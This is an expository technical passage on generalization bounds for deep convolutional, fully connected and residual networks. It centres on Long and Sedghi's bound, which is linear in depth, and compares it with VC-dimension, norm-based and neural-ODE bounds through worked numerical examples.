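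Another way out is to apply uniform convergence to a simpler stand-in for the trained predictor. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, split the generalization gap of a predictor $f$ into three parts, using a stand-in $g$:

$$R(f)-\hat R(f)=\big[R(f)-R(g)\big]+\big[R(g)-\hat R(g)\big]+\big[\hat R(g)-\hat R(f)\big].$$

Only the middle part needs a uniform bound. In regression, $g$ can be the predictor that the same method would have learned from noiseless labels. Negrea and colleagues also treat an example modelled on one by Nagarajan and Kolter, where discarding a few bits of information about the training data is enough to obtain a suitable $g$. The difficulty is then in bounding the other two parts, which takes a separate argument for each problem.

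In *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails*, Glasgow, Wei and colleagues (2022) show that one-sided uniform bounds also fail for a linear classifier and a two-layer network, under the stronger assumption that a bound must work for a whole family of data distributions rather than a single one. They also prove, without uniform convergence, that classifiers whose margin is close to the largest achievable one generalize well in both settings, although some with half that margin do not generalize at all. Ordinary margin bounds cannot reproduce such a sudden change. A bound proportional to $1/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the margin, has to be large enough to cover the failing classifier, so it is still at least half as large for the good one.

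## How did a bound for convolutional and fully connected networks become linear in depth?

The norm products that make the 2017 bounds vacuous increase a bound much less when they appear inside a logarithm. Ten layers with spectral norm 3 have a product of 59,049, but its logarithm is only about 11. Another such layer triples the product and adds 1.1 to the logarithm. In *Generalization Bounds for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Long and Sedghi (2019) proved a bound in which the norms appear inside a logarithm. However, the bound includes the number of trainable parameters $W$ as a factor, which norm-based bounds were designed to avoid.

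### The setting and the theorem

The basic version of the theorem covers a convolutional network with $L$ trainable layers. Each layer has $c$ input channels, $c$ output channels and $k \times k$ kernels, so the trainable layers have $W=Lk^2c^2$ weights in total. The activation can be the ReLU or any other function that doesn't enlarge a signal or the difference between two signals. A fixed final layer, whose weight vector has length 1, produces a single output. Inputs have length at most 1.

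Let $A_i$ be the operator matrix of layer $i$, and let $A_i^0$ be its value at the start of training. Long and Sedghi assume that every $A_i^0$ has spectral norm exactly 1. The distance from initialization is

$$\beta=\sum_{i=1}^L\beta_i,\qquad \beta_i=\|A_i-A_i^0\|,$$

where the norms are spectral norms. The loss lies between 0 and 1, and $\lambda\ge1$ is its Lipschitz constant with respect to the network's output. For the ramp loss with margin $\gamma$, $\lambda=1/\gamma$.

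For any $\beta\ge5$ fixed in advance, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every network within distance $\beta$ of the initial one satisfies

$$R(f)\;\le\;\hat R(f)+C\sqrt{\frac{W(\beta+\ln\lambda)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $C$ is an unspecified constant. To allow for whatever distance training produces, Long and Sedghi use doubling ranges of $\beta$, like those for the norms in the 2015 bound.

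The number of pixels does not appear in the bound because $W$ counts each kernel weight once and the spectral norm, unlike the Frobenius norm, does not sum over the copies of the kernel. The margin $\gamma$ is now inside the logarithm, so halving it has the same effect as raising $\beta$ by about 0.7, whereas in the 2017 bounds it doubles the complexity term.

### From one layer to the whole network

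The proof measures how much the loss can change when the parameters change. Take two networks $f$ and $\tilde f$ that differ only in layer $j$. As in the 2017 proofs, the layers below can enlarge the input to layer $j$, and the layers above can enlarge the resulting change, by at most their spectral norms. Since each initial norm is 1, $\|A_i\|\le1+\beta_i$, and therefore

$$|f(x)-\tilde f(x)|\;\le\;\Big(\prod_{i\ne j}(1+\beta_i)\Big)\,\|A_j-\tilde A_j\|.$$

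For a given total $\beta$, the product is largest when all layers have moved equally far, which gives

$$\prod_{i=1}^L(1+\beta_i)\;\le\;\Big(1+\frac\beta L\Big)^L\;\le\;e^\beta.$$

With $\beta=10$, the middle expression is 1,024 for ten layers and about 13,800 for a hundred, and it never exceeds $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Spreading a fixed amount of movement over more layers therefore raises the product, but the product stays below a limit that does not depend on $L$.

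If the two networks differ in every layer, one can turn the first into the second by replacing one layer at a time. Each replacement changes the loss by at most $\lambda e^\beta\|A_j-\tilde A_j\|$, and the changes add up:

$$|\ell_f-\ell_{\tilde f}|\;\le\;\lambda e^\beta\sum_{j=1}^L\|A_j-\tilde A_j\|.$$

(The order of the replacements matters slightly. If the layers whose new versions are closer to the starting point go first, no intermediate network is further than $\beta$ from initialization.)

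### Covering the parameters

The permitted kernels form a ball of radius $\beta$ in $W$ dimensions, with distance measured by the sum of spectral norms in the last formula. To cover this ball with balls of radius $r$, we choose as many centres in it as possible that are all more than $r$ apart. Every point of the large ball then lies within $r$ of a centre, since otherwise we could add that point as another centre. Balls of radius $r/2$ around the centres do not overlap, and they all fit into a ball of radius $\beta+r/2$, which is at most $3\beta/2$ when $r \le \beta$. Volume grows as the $W$-th power of the radius, so there are at most $(3\beta/r)^W$ centres.

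For an error of $u$ in the loss, it is enough to choose $r=u/(\lambda e^\beta)$. This gives

$$\ln N(u)\;\le\;W\ln\frac{3\kappa}{u},\qquad \kappa=\beta\lambda e^\beta.$$

$\kappa$ is still exponential in $\beta$, but its logarithm is a sum, $\ln\kappa=\beta+\ln\beta+\ln\lambda$. If a network is a thousand times more sensitive to its parameters, the grid must be a thousand times finer in each direction, which adds only about 7 per parameter to $\ln N$.

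The 2017 covering bound cannot use the logarithm in this way, because it approximates a weight matrix by an average of $m$ simple pieces, and the $m$ it needs grows with the square of the norm product. *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks* (Graf, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) shows how close the two methods are. With $2W$ kinds of pieces for $W$ weights, the number of different averages of $m$ pieces is at most $(2W)^m$, which leads to a norm-based bound, and also at most $(1+m)^{2W}$, which leads to a parameter-counting bound. For five weights and $m=1{,}000$, these limits are $10^{1000}$ and about $10^{30}$. With far more weights than pieces, the first limit is smaller.

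### Keeping the exponential inside the logarithm

The usual next step is Dudley's entropy integral. The estimate $(3\kappa/u)^W$ falls to 1 only at $u=3\kappa$. Integrating $\sqrt{\ln N(u)}$ up to that point gives about $2.7\,\kappa\sqrt W$, so the complexity term would be of order

$$\kappa\sqrt{\frac Wn}=\beta\lambda e^\beta\sqrt{\frac Wn},$$

and the exponential would be back outside the logarithm. Long and Sedghi instead use an inequality by Giné and Guillou (2001), in *On consistency of kernel density estimators for randomly censored data*, a paper about estimating probability densities from incomplete observations. For functions between 0 and 1 whose covering numbers are at most $(\kappa/u)^W$, with $\kappa\ge5$ and $n$ large enough, it bounds the gap by a constant times

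$$\sqrt{\frac{W\ln\kappa+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The improvement is possible because the loss is bounded. Two losses between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1, so a single function covers the whole class at every scale above 1. The estimate $(3\kappa/u)^W$ is far too large at those scales, which contribute most of the integral up to $3\kappa$.

The entropy integral can use the same fact. If one stops it at $u=1/2$, as the version given at the start allows for functions of size at most 1, it yields

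$$\mathrm{Rad}\;\le\;\frac{12}{\sqrt n}\int_0^{1/2}\sqrt{W\ln\frac{3\kappa}u}\;du\;\le\;6\sqrt{\frac{W(1+\ln 6\kappa)}{n}}.$$

So one needs the inequality of Giné and Guillou only when applying the entropy integral in the standard way, without this cutoff. The cutoff also gives explicit constants. Graf and colleagues point out that neither $C$ nor the smallest permitted $n$ is readily available for Long and Sedghi's theorem, and they use Dudley's integral to derive a bound of similar form with all its constants explicit.

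An explicit inequality of the Giné-Guillou type does exist, in *Adaptive estimation of a distribution function and its density in sup-norm loss* (2008). If the functions span a range of length 1 and have covering numbers of at most $(a/u)^W$, the largest gap in the class is on average at most

$$\frac{30}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\frac{W\ln(10a)}n}+2700\,\frac{W\ln(10a)}n.$$

The second term is smaller than the first only when $n$ exceeds $16{,}200\,W\ln(10a)$. According to the paper, these constants may be far from optimal.

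### What "linear in depth" means

The theorem contains no explicit depth factor. $L$ enters implicitly, through $W$ and $\beta$. Suppose that every layer has the same number of weights, $W/L=w$, and that training moves every layer by the same spectral distance $b$. Then $W=Lw$ and $\beta=Lb$, and the leading term is

$$\sqrt{\frac{W\beta}n}=L\sqrt{\frac{wb}n}.$$

The bound is linear in the sense that going from ten layers to twenty doubles it. The same change multiplies the 2015 bound by 1,024, even if every layer has norm 1.

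Under other assumptions, the bound grows at a different rate. It grows as $\sqrt L$ if the total movement $\beta$ stays the same as layers of fixed width are added, or if the layers become narrower so that $W$ stays the same and each still moves by $b$. If the width is fixed but each layer moves further in deeper networks, for example in proportion to $L$, the bound grows as $L^{3/2}$. The theorem does not determine which case applies, because that depends on training.

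Long and Sedghi also prove a version for networks with a small training loss. For any $\eta>0$ there is a constant $C$ such that

$$R(f)\;\le\;(1+\eta)\hat R(f)+C\,\frac{W(\beta+\ln(\lambda n))+\ln(1/\delta)}n.$$

Without the square root, the complexity term shrinks nearly as fast as $1/n$, but with fixed $w$ and $b$ it grows as $L^2$. With or without the square root, the number of examples needed for a given guarantee is roughly proportional to $L^2$. The bound without the square root is better only when there are many more examples than parameters. For a network with 1,000 parameters, $\beta=10$, $\lambda=1$ and five million examples, the term is 0.005 without the square root and 0.045 with it, ignoring constants.

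The logarithm does not depend on any special property of convolutions or ReLUs. Sonoda, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why and When Deep is Better than Shallow*, consider layers that map a bounded space to itself and have a fixed number of parameters. The part of their complexity bound that depends on depth grows linearly in $L$ if a layer can stretch distances by a factor greater than 1, and as $\sqrt{L\ln L}$ otherwise. On an unbounded space the exponential can return, because the distance between two outputs can grow exponentially. The bounded loss prevents this in Long and Sedghi's proof. Sonoda and colleagues also construct layers that store a symbol, shift the ones already stored and expand the result, and the covering numbers of these layers grow as fast as the estimate allows. A better proof therefore cannot remove the linear growth for every class of layers, although trained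 networks need not behave like this construction.

### Fully connected layers and larger initial norms

The general theorem allows convolutional layers, with optional pooling, followed by fully connected ones. Inputs can have length up to $B$, the network can have several outputs, and the initial spectral norms can be as large as $1+\nu$. For fully connected layers, $\beta_i$ is the spectral norm of the change in the weight matrix itself. The proof is the same, except that the sensitivity to the parameters becomes

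$$\kappa=B\lambda\beta\Big(1+\nu+\frac\beta L\Big)^L,$$

and for a loss between 0 and 1 the complexity term is, whenever $\kappa\ge5$,

$$C\sqrt{\frac{W\big(\beta+\nu L+\ln(B\lambda\beta)\big)+\ln(1/\delta)}n}.$$

Larger initial norms thus add a term proportional to $L$ to the $\beta$ under the square root. For ten wide layers with the common ReLU initialization, whose spectral norms are about 2.8, $\nu L$ is about 18, whereas the product of the norms is about 33,000. At fixed width the bound is still linear in depth, now even if the total movement does not grow with depth.

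Replacing $\ln(1+\nu+\beta/L)^L$ with $\beta+\nu L$ makes the formula simpler but looser. For the ten layers just described, the logarithm at small $\beta$ is about 10 instead of 18. One can also leave the initialization out altogether. Graf and colleagues show that the intermediate steps of the proof give a bound with

$$W\ln\Big(\lambda B\,\Big(\prod_{i=1}^L s_i\Big)\sum_{i=1}^L s_i\Big)$$

under the square root, where $s_i$ limits the spectral norm of layer $i$. Apart from the last sum, each layer contributes the logarithm of its own norm.

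This form has an advantage over the 2017 bounds when the training set grows. In Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments, the product of spectral norms grew about as fast as the training set size $n$. Inside the logarithm, this growth adds only $\ln n$, so a term of order $\sqrt{W\ln n/n}$ still shrinks.

### Two worked examples

Long and Sedghi compare their bound with earlier ones on a fully connected network in which every layer has width $h$ and starts as the identity matrix. They assume training adds $H/\sqrt h$ to each layer, where $H$ is a Hadamard matrix, a square matrix with entries $\pm1$ and perpendicular rows. The added matrix has spectral norm 1 and, in their construction, eigenvalues $+1$ and $-1$. Each trained layer therefore has eigenvalues 2 and 0 and spectral norm 2, so $W=Lh^2$, $\beta=L$ and $\nu=0$.

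For $L=10$, $h=1{,}024$, $\lambda=1$ and 50,000 examples, the new bound is

$$\frac{hL}{\sqrt n}=\frac{1{,}024\times10}{224}\approx46,$$

without constants. The 2017 covering bound, with the initial weights as its reference matrices, has the form $2^LL^{3/2}h\ln(hL)/\sqrt n$ and comes to about 1.4 million. The $\sqrt L$ bound of Golowich and colleagues is larger still, at about $5\times10^{14}$, because each layer has a Frobenius norm of about 45.

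The norm product accurately measures this network's sensitivity. The matrices share an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2 and only positive entries. ReLUs leave positive entries unchanged, so ten layers stretch this vector by a factor of 1,024. The new bound is smaller because of the logarithm, not because it accounts for layers that stretch in different directions.

The value of 46 is still vacuous. Even with $C=1$, reducing the term to 1 would take $W\beta$ examples, about 105 million, or ten per parameter. With the explicit constants from the truncated entropy integral, the bound on the gap for this network is about 600.

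The other example is convolutional. Each layer starts as the identity and training adds $1/k^2$ to every kernel entry, which raises the layer's spectral norm from 1 to $1+c$. Ignoring the edges of the image, we get $\beta=cL$, and the new bound is $c^{3/2}kL/\sqrt n$. The 2017 covering bound for images of $d$ by $d$ pixels is

$$\frac{(c+1)^L\sqrt c\,(d^2/k)\,L^{3/2}\ln(dcL)}{\sqrt n}.$$

With 64 channels, 3-by-3 kernels, 32-by-32 images, ten layers and 50,000 examples, the two values are about 69 and $5\times10^{21}$. This is an extreme case, in which every layer ends up with a spectral norm of 65. If training changes each weight by one sixty-fourth as much, the norms rise only to 2, and the values are about 9 and about 2 million. The simplification to $e^\beta$ also loosens the bound considerably in the extreme case. Keeping $\ln\left((1+\beta/L)^L\right)$ replaces 640 with 42 and lowers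 the bound from 69 to about 19.

### Comparison with the VC dimension

The classical bound based on the VC dimension is also linear in depth at fixed width, and it makes no use of norms. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest VC dimension of a ReLU network with $W$ parameters and $L$ layers lies between constant multiples of

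$$WL\ln(W/L)\quad\text{and}\quad WL\ln W.$$

The best earlier upper bounds on the VC dimension of a network with $W$ weights and $L$ layers were of order $W^2$ and $WL\ln W+WL^2$. The effect of depth varies with the activation function. For units that output only 0 or 1, the VC dimension is of order $W\ln W$ regardless of depth. For piecewise polynomial activations of higher degree, the known upper bounds grow at most quadratically with $L$.

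To see where $L$ comes from, fix $m$ inputs and regard the network as a function of its weights. The input to a first-layer unit is linear in the weights, and its sign decides whether the ReLU is on or off. These signs divide the space of weights into regions. Within a region every second-layer unit receives a fixed polynomial of degree at most 2, whose signs divide the region further, and so on up the network. In layer $i$ the polynomials have degree at most $i$ and depend on all $W_i$ weights up to that layer. A classical result says that $q$ polynomials of degree $i$ in $W_i$ variables have at most

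$$2\left(\frac{2e\,q\,i}{W_i}\right)^{W_i}$$

combinations of signs. Multiplying over the layers adds the exponents $W_1+W_2+\dots+W_L$. With equal layers the sum is $W(L+1)/2$, because the weights of the first layer count $L$ times and those of the last layer once. Labelling $m$ points in every way takes $2^m$ combinations, so $m$ can be at most of order $WL\ln W$.

The lower bound comes from a network that stores the desired labels as binary digits of its first-layer weights. Each input selects one weight and one of its digits, and the remaining layers read out that digit. Since more layers allow more digits per weight, the number of labels the network can store grows with the number of weights times the number of layers.

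Dividing the VC dimension by $n$ and taking the square root gives a bound that can be compared with the others. The table extends the Hadamard example to other depths, again with width 1,024, 50,000 examples and no constants. The VC column is for a binary classifier with the same $W$ and $L$.

| Layers | Long and Sedghi | VC dimension | 2017 covering bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23 | 90 | 14,000 |
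| 10 | 46 | 184 | 1.4 million |
| 20 | 92 | 376 | 4.3 billion |
| 50 | 229 | 965 | $2\times10^{19}$ |

With $\beta=L$, $W\beta$ equals $WL$, so in this example the two parameter-counting bounds differ only by a factor of $\sqrt{\ln W}$, which is about 4. The linear growth therefore doesn't come from the norms themselves. The new theorem also covers margins, general Lipschitz losses and activations that aren't piecewise linear, and its bound can be smaller when the weights move little.

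### When does a small distance help?

If each layer moves by $b$ on average, the new bound is smaller than the VC bound by a factor of about $\sqrt{\ln W/b}$, as long as the initial norms are 1 and $\beta$ is large enough that the other logarithms don't matter. For ten million parameters, this factor is 4 at $b=1$ and 5.7 at $b=0.5$. The lower bound on the VC dimension doesn't rule out this improvement, because the network in its proof uses weights as large as $2^{m+2}$ to read out $m$ digits, and such weights are very far from any usual initialization.

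Near initialization there is a separate result. In the basic setting with $\beta<5$, Long and Sedghi bound the gap by

$$C\left(\beta\lambda\sqrt{\frac Wn}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}n}\right).$$

This bound comes from the standard entropy integral. Here $e^\beta$ is below 149, so it can be included in the constant. As $\beta$ goes to 0, only the second term remains, and a similar term appears even in the bound for a single network chosen in advance.

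Ledent, Mustafa and colleagues (2019), in *Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks*, credit Long and Sedghi with "effectively removing the exponential dependence on depth", but object that bounds based on the number of parameters, unlike their own, do not go to zero as the weights approach initialization. This is true of the square-root formula but not of the result for small $\beta$. The objection still matters in practice, because with a million parameters, 50,000 examples, $\lambda=1$ and $C=1$, the first term of the small-$\beta$ result is below 1 only if $\beta$ is below 0.22. In a ten-layer network, that allows each layer to move by about 2% of its initial norm.

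The bound is even weaker when the initial norms exceed 1, because the general theorem then replaces $\beta\lambda$ with $B\lambda\beta(1+\nu+\beta/L)^L$. This term still vanishes with $\beta$, but it again contains a product that is exponential in depth. For ten layers with initial norm 2.8 and the same $W$ and $n$, $\beta$ would have to be below about 0.000007. The alternative square-root formula has a term $\nu L$ that remains however little the weights move.

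The linear rate does not hold for small movements either. For fully connected layers of width $h$ that start with norm 1 and each move by a small distance $b$, the term in the new bound is $L^{3/2}hb/\sqrt n$. The 2017 covering bound gives the same expression, up to constants and logarithms, when the change in each layer affects all directions equally. When the change is concentrated in one row, the 2017 bound gives a value up to $h$ times smaller. For these networks, the new bound improves on the 2017 bound after large movements, when the norm product is large.

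A logarithm also makes a bound less responsive to the norms. Graf and colleagues trained ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small images in 200 classes. They trained it once normally and once with strict limits on the layers' Lipschitz constants and distances from initialization. The test error was 0.62 both times, but the generalization gap fell from 0.62 to 0.21 with the limits. Their norm-based bound fell by a factor of about 50,000, from $4.5\times10^{13}$ to $8.9\times10^8$. Their parameter-counting bound, which has the norms in a logarithm, fell only from 1,100 to 890. Both bounds were vacuous, and the parameter-counting bound, though far smaller, was less informative about the change in the gap.

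### The experiment

Long and Sedghi trained a ten-layer convolutional network similar to VGG on CIFAR-10, using dropout, which switches off random units during training. They widened the network by adding channels to every layer and tried different initial learning rates and batch sizes of 32, 64 and 128. They averaged the results for each setting over five random initializations.

The gap between training and test error increased with $W\beta$, the main quantity in the bound, but stayed almost flat as $W$ alone increased. Long and Sedghi's explanation, which is consistent with the bound, is that wider networks ended up closer to their initialization, although the measured distances fluctuated. For the bound itself to stay flat, the distance $\beta$ would have to fall in proportion to $1/W$. Doubling the number of channels roughly quadruples $W$, so it would have to cut $\beta$ to a quarter.

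Like the 2017 experiment on AlexNet, this experiment did not test the dependence on depth, because all its networks had ten layers. Long and Sedghi describe linear growth as "more aligned with practical observations" than exponential growth, but supporting this would require experiments on networks of different depths.

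## What happens to depth in other bounds for convolutional and residual networks?

Long and Sedghi avoid an exponential dependence on depth by keeping the norms inside a logarithm, but their bound depends on the number of parameters. Other bounds for convolutional and residual networks often scale with the product of the layer norms.

### A Jacobian in place of the product

For a fixed input, every ReLU in a network is either on or off, so the network multiplies that input by a single matrix, its Jacobian. The Jacobian's spectral norm is at most the product of the layers' spectral norms and usually much smaller. Li, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *On Tighter Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, use it instead of the product. Suppose every weight matrix has rank at most $r$, and $J$ limits the Jacobian's norm for all training inputs and all permitted weights. For a loss with values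 up to $b$, their complexity bound is, up to a constant,

$$\min\Big\{\frac{BJ}{\gamma},\,b\Big\}\sqrt{\frac{Lhr\,\ln C}{n}}.$$

Here $C$ contains the Jacobian norms of the layers below and above any one layer. The proof writes each matrix as a product of two thin matrices with $2hr$ entries in total, then lays a grid over the $2Lhr$ entries from all $L$ layers. The upper limit of the entropy integral is the largest value the loss can take, which becomes the factor in front of the bound.

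When the layer norms are 1, the bound grows as $\sqrt L$. When they are 2, $\ln C$ can grow in proportion to $L$, so the bound grows linearly in $L$ if the loss stays below 1. If the loss has no upper limit, the bound can grow as $2^LL$.

The Jacobian factor in front of the bound does little to tighten it for classification. If the ratio $BJ/\gamma$ is below $1/\sqrt2$, the margin loss is 1, as it is when the norm-product ratio is too small. The minimum therefore lies between 0.71 and 1 in every useful case, which leaves a parameter-counting bound.

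Li and colleagues trained a simplified VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 and found Jacobian norms about 100 times smaller than the norm products. The product grew exponentially with depth, while the Jacobian norm grew more slowly than $L^2$, so they treat $\ln C$ as nearly constant. But the theorem requires an upper bound that holds for every network in the class, and they acknowledge that their experiments could only estimate such quantities from training.

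For convolutional layers, they assume that the kernels are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Suppose each kernel covers $k$ neighbouring numbers and moves $s$ places at a time. A full set of $k$ such kernels preserves the length of every patch, but each number belongs to $k/s$ patches, so the layer multiplies the signal's squared length by $k/s$. Its spectral norm is therefore $\sqrt{k/s}$, and $J$ can reach $(k/s)^{L/2}$. The norm is 1 when patches don't overlap and 2 when $k=4s$. Ledent and colleagues object that typical convolutional architectures, such as VGG, violate the assumption of unit-length kernels.

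### What weight sharing does and does not change

Lin and Zhang (2019), in *Generalization Bounds for Convolutional Neural Networks*, write out the operator matrix of a small convolution. A 2-by-2 kernel fits into a 3-by-4 input at six positions, so the matrix is 6 by 12. Its 24 nonzero entries are six copies of each of the kernel's four weights, so if the kernel has Euclidean length $a$, the matrix has Frobenius norm $a\sqrt6$.

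A grid that approximates this layer only has to cover the four weights, because they determine all six rows. The logarithm of the covering number is 4 times a logarithm, compared with 72 times the same logarithm for an unrestricted 6-by-12 matrix with the same Frobenius norm. The number of positions appears only as a $\sqrt6$ inside the logarithm.

However, a layer's effect on a signal depends on its whole operator matrix, whether or not the entries are copies. For example, if a kernel consists of the single weight 2, its operator matrix doubles the entire signal. Ten such layers have only ten parameters, but an error in the first layer's output is 512 times larger when it reaches the top. Weight sharing thus reduces the number of weights to choose in each layer, but every later layer can still multiply an error by up to its spectral norm.

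In Lin and Zhang's bound, layer $i$ has $W_i$ weights with Frobenius norm $a_i$, applied at $m_i$ positions, and its operator matrix has spectral norm $s_i$. Up to constants, the complexity term is

$$\frac1{\sqrt n}\left(\frac{B}{\gamma}\,L^2\Big(\prod_{i=1}^Ls_i\Big)\sum_{i=1}^L\frac{W_i^2\,a_i\sqrt{m_i}}{s_i}\right)^{1/4}.$$

For similar layers, the bound grows as $L^{3/4}$ at norm 1 and as $2^{L/4}L^{3/4}$ at norm 2. The exponential factor appears because the proof simplifies each layer's covering number by replacing $\ln(1+x)$, where $x$ includes the norm product, with the larger $\sqrt x$. When $x$ is one million, $\sqrt x$ is 1,000, while the logarithm is about 14. Keeping the logarithm would give linear growth at norm 2, much as in Long and Sedghi's bound.

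Ledent and colleagues measure the kernels by their norms instead of counting weights. Let $b_i$ be the sum of the lengths of layer $i$'s kernels, after subtracting reference kernels such as the initial ones, and let $m_i$ be the number of positions left after pooling. For inputs of length at most 1, a simple form of their bound is, up to logarithms,

$$\frac1{\gamma\sqrt n}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^LT_i^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2},\qquad T_i=\Big(\prod_{j\ne i}s_j\Big)\,b_i\sqrt{m_i}.$$

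In the last layer, which is fully connected, the Frobenius norm takes the place of $b_i\sqrt{m_i}$.

The proof treats every patch of every training image as a separate data point for a linear predictor, and requires the approximation to be accurate at all points at once. The number of points enters only through a logarithm. For the 3-by-3 averaging kernel on 32-by-32 images, the 2017 covering bound multiplies the kernel's length of 1/3 by 1,024, which gives about 341 per layer. This proof's bound multiplies it by only $\sqrt{1024}=32$, which gives about 11. For ten such layers, the correction factor falls from about 11,000 to about 340.

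The bound also depends less on the number of classes than the 2017 bound does. If the last layer has 1,000 rows of length 1, the 2017 bound uses the sum of their lengths, which is 1,000, while this one uses the Frobenius norm, which is about 32.

Depth enters the bound much as it did in work from 2017. With fixed $b_i$ and $m_i$, the bound grows as $L^{3/2}$ when the spectral norms are 1 and about as $2^LL^{3/2}$ when they are 2. Ledent and colleagues describe a trade-off over which quantities go inside the logarithm. Leaving the spectral norms outside it allows the bound to shrink as the weights approach their initial values.

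### Sparse connections

A unit in a convolutional layer reads only a small patch. Galanti, Xu and colleagues, in *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Sparse Neural Networks*, build this into the exponential peeling argument of Golowich and colleagues. Let $a_i$ now be the Frobenius norm of the kernel weights in layer $i$, $k_i$ the number of positions in a patch, and $x_{t,j}$ pixel $j$ of training image $t$. For a network with one output,

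$$\mathrm{Rad}\le\frac1n\Big(\prod_{i=1}^La_i\Big)\Big(1+\sqrt{2L\ln2+2\sum_{i<L}\ln k_i}\Big)\sqrt{\prod_{i<L}k_i\;\max_j\sum_{t=1}^n\|x_{t,j}\|^2}.$$

When the proof peels off a layer, the squared random sum for a unit is at most $a_i^2$ times the total of the squared sums for its $k_i$ input positions. That total is at most $k_i$ times its largest term. The layer therefore contributes a factor of $a_i\sqrt{k_i}$ to the bound, whereas the Frobenius norm of its operator matrix is $a_i\sqrt{m_i}$. For 3-by-3 kernels on 32-by-32 images, the kernel norm is multiplied by 3 instead of 32.

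The patch sizes still multiply across layers, so nine layers of 3-by-3 kernels contribute a factor of $3^9$, or about 20,000. The last factor can offset this because it contains only one pixel at a time. Suppose an image has $2^L$ pixels, each unit takes input from two positions, and patches don't overlap. The patch sizes multiply to $2^{L-1}$. If no pixel's squared length exceeds $\beta$ times the average, each pixel holds at most a fraction $\beta/2^L$ of the image's squared length, and the two powers of 2 cancel. The bound then grows as $\sqrt L$ when the kernel norms are 1 and as $2^L\sqrt L$ when they are 2.

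Overlapping patches spoil the cancellation. For the nine 3-by-3 layers on an image of 1,024 equally bright pixels, a factor of about 600 remains.

The proof doesn't require weight sharing. If every position has its own kernel, $a_i$ is the largest kernel norm in the layer. Galanti and colleagues infer that sparse networks can generalize well without shared weights, although an upper bound can't show that sharing brings no further benefit.

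An earlier version, *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Compositionally Sparse Neural Networks* (2023), compares its explicit factor of $\sqrt L$ with the $L^{3/2}$ of Ledent and colleagues. But the two bounds contain products of different norms, and a product of Frobenius norms can outweigh the benefit of the smaller explicit factor, as it does for fully connected layers.

### What identity connections do to the product

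A residual block adds its input to the output of a small network, called the residual branch, and computes for example $x+V\phi(Ux)$. The branch multiplies the distance between two inputs by at most $\rho=\|V\|\,\|U\|$, and the identity connection carries the original distance along. The factor for one layer therefore changes from $\|A\|$ to $1+\rho$, and for the whole network we get

$$\prod_{i=1}^L(1+\rho_i)\;\le\;e^{\rho_1+\cdots+\rho_L}.$$

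At equal norms, this is worse than for a plain network. Residual branches of norm 1 can stretch a signal by a factor of up to $2^L$, and branches of norm 2 by up to $3^L$, compared with 1 and $2^L$ for plain layers. But a residual network can work with much weaker branches. Ten plain layers of norm 0.1 shrink every signal by a factor of at least ten billion, while ten residual blocks with branches of norm 0.1 stretch it by a factor of at most 2.6.

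Li and colleagues obtain the same formula for residual networks as for plain ones, with the branch's inner width replacing the rank $r$. When the branches have norm 1, $J$ can be as large as $2^L$, so the bound for a bounded loss already grows linearly with depth.

Huang, Sun and Wu (2026), in *On Compatible Generalization Bounds of Deep Residual Networks*, describe an earlier bound by E, Ma and Wang that uses a path norm and has no explicit depth factor. Each residual block contributes the matrix $I+2|V||U|$ to the norm, where the bars mean absolute values of the entries. When these matrices are multiplied, a path through $j$ residual branches gets an extra weight of $2^j$. If $|V||U|$ is the same single number in every block, the product over $L$ blocks is $3^L$ when that number is 1, $5^L$ when it is 2, and less than $e^2$ (about 7.4) at any depth when it is $1/L$.

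### Bounds that stay finite as depth grows

Scaling every branch by $1/L$ turns a residual network into a sequence of small steps. As $L$ grows, the steps merge into a continuous motion described by a differential equation, and the limiting model is called a neural ordinary differential equation. Marion (2023), in *Generalization bounds for neural ordinary differential equations and deep residual networks*, proved a bound for both the limit and the finite network

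$$x_{i+1}=x_i+\frac1L\,A_{i+1}\,\phi(x_i).$$

The theorem assumes bounded inputs and labels, a Lipschitz loss, and absolute weights that add up to at most $M$ in each layer. It also requires neighbouring layers to be similar, so that no weight changes by more than $K/L$ from one layer to the next. Apart from a confidence term, the bound on the gap is then

$$c_M\left((h+1)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(Mhn)}n}+\frac{h^2\sqrt K}{n^{1/4}}\right),$$

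where $c_M$ grows roughly as $e^{2M}$. It does not contain $L$, because each weight follows a slowly changing curve through the layers. Following such a curve to within $u$ takes about $K/u$ steps up or down, whether it passes through 100 layers or 100,000.

The requirement on neighbouring layers is strong. With independent random initialization, neighbouring matrices differ by amounts that don't shrink with $L$, so $K$ grows in proportion to $L$ and a factor of $\sqrt L$ returns. Marion instead proposes choosing initial weights that vary smoothly with depth.

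Marion's bound stays finite but can still be large. For width 30, $M=K=1$, inputs and labels of length at most 1, a loss with Lipschitz constant 1 and 50,000 examples, its second term alone is about 5,000. The 2017 covering bound, applied to the same networks without the requirement on neighbouring layers, grows only as $\sqrt{L/n}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Marion's bound is the smaller of the two only beyond $h^4\sqrt n$ layers, about 180 million in this example.

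The slow rate $n^{-1/4}$ comes from using a cover at a single scale. Dudley's entropy integral would give $1/\sqrt n$ from the same covering numbers, because $\sqrt{1/u}$ is integrable near zero.

Marion also trained networks of depth 1,000 and width 30 on MNIST. The generalization gap was larger when neighbouring layers differed more, but those networks had trained for different lengths of time, which could affect both the gap and the differences. Penalizing the differences gives better evidence, since it reduced the gap, although it did not improve the test loss.

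Huang and colleagues removed both the slow rate and, for finite networks, the requirement on neighbouring layers. Their blocks compute $x+\frac TL\big(V\phi(Ux+u)+v\big)$ for a fixed number $T$. If inputs and labels are bounded, and $M$ limits the norms of all weight matrices and of the added vectors $u$ and $v$, the gap for ReLU networks is at most of order

$$\frac{hM}{\sqrt n}\Big(B\sqrt{\ln(2d)}+1+T(1+2M)\Big)\,e^{2TM^2},$$

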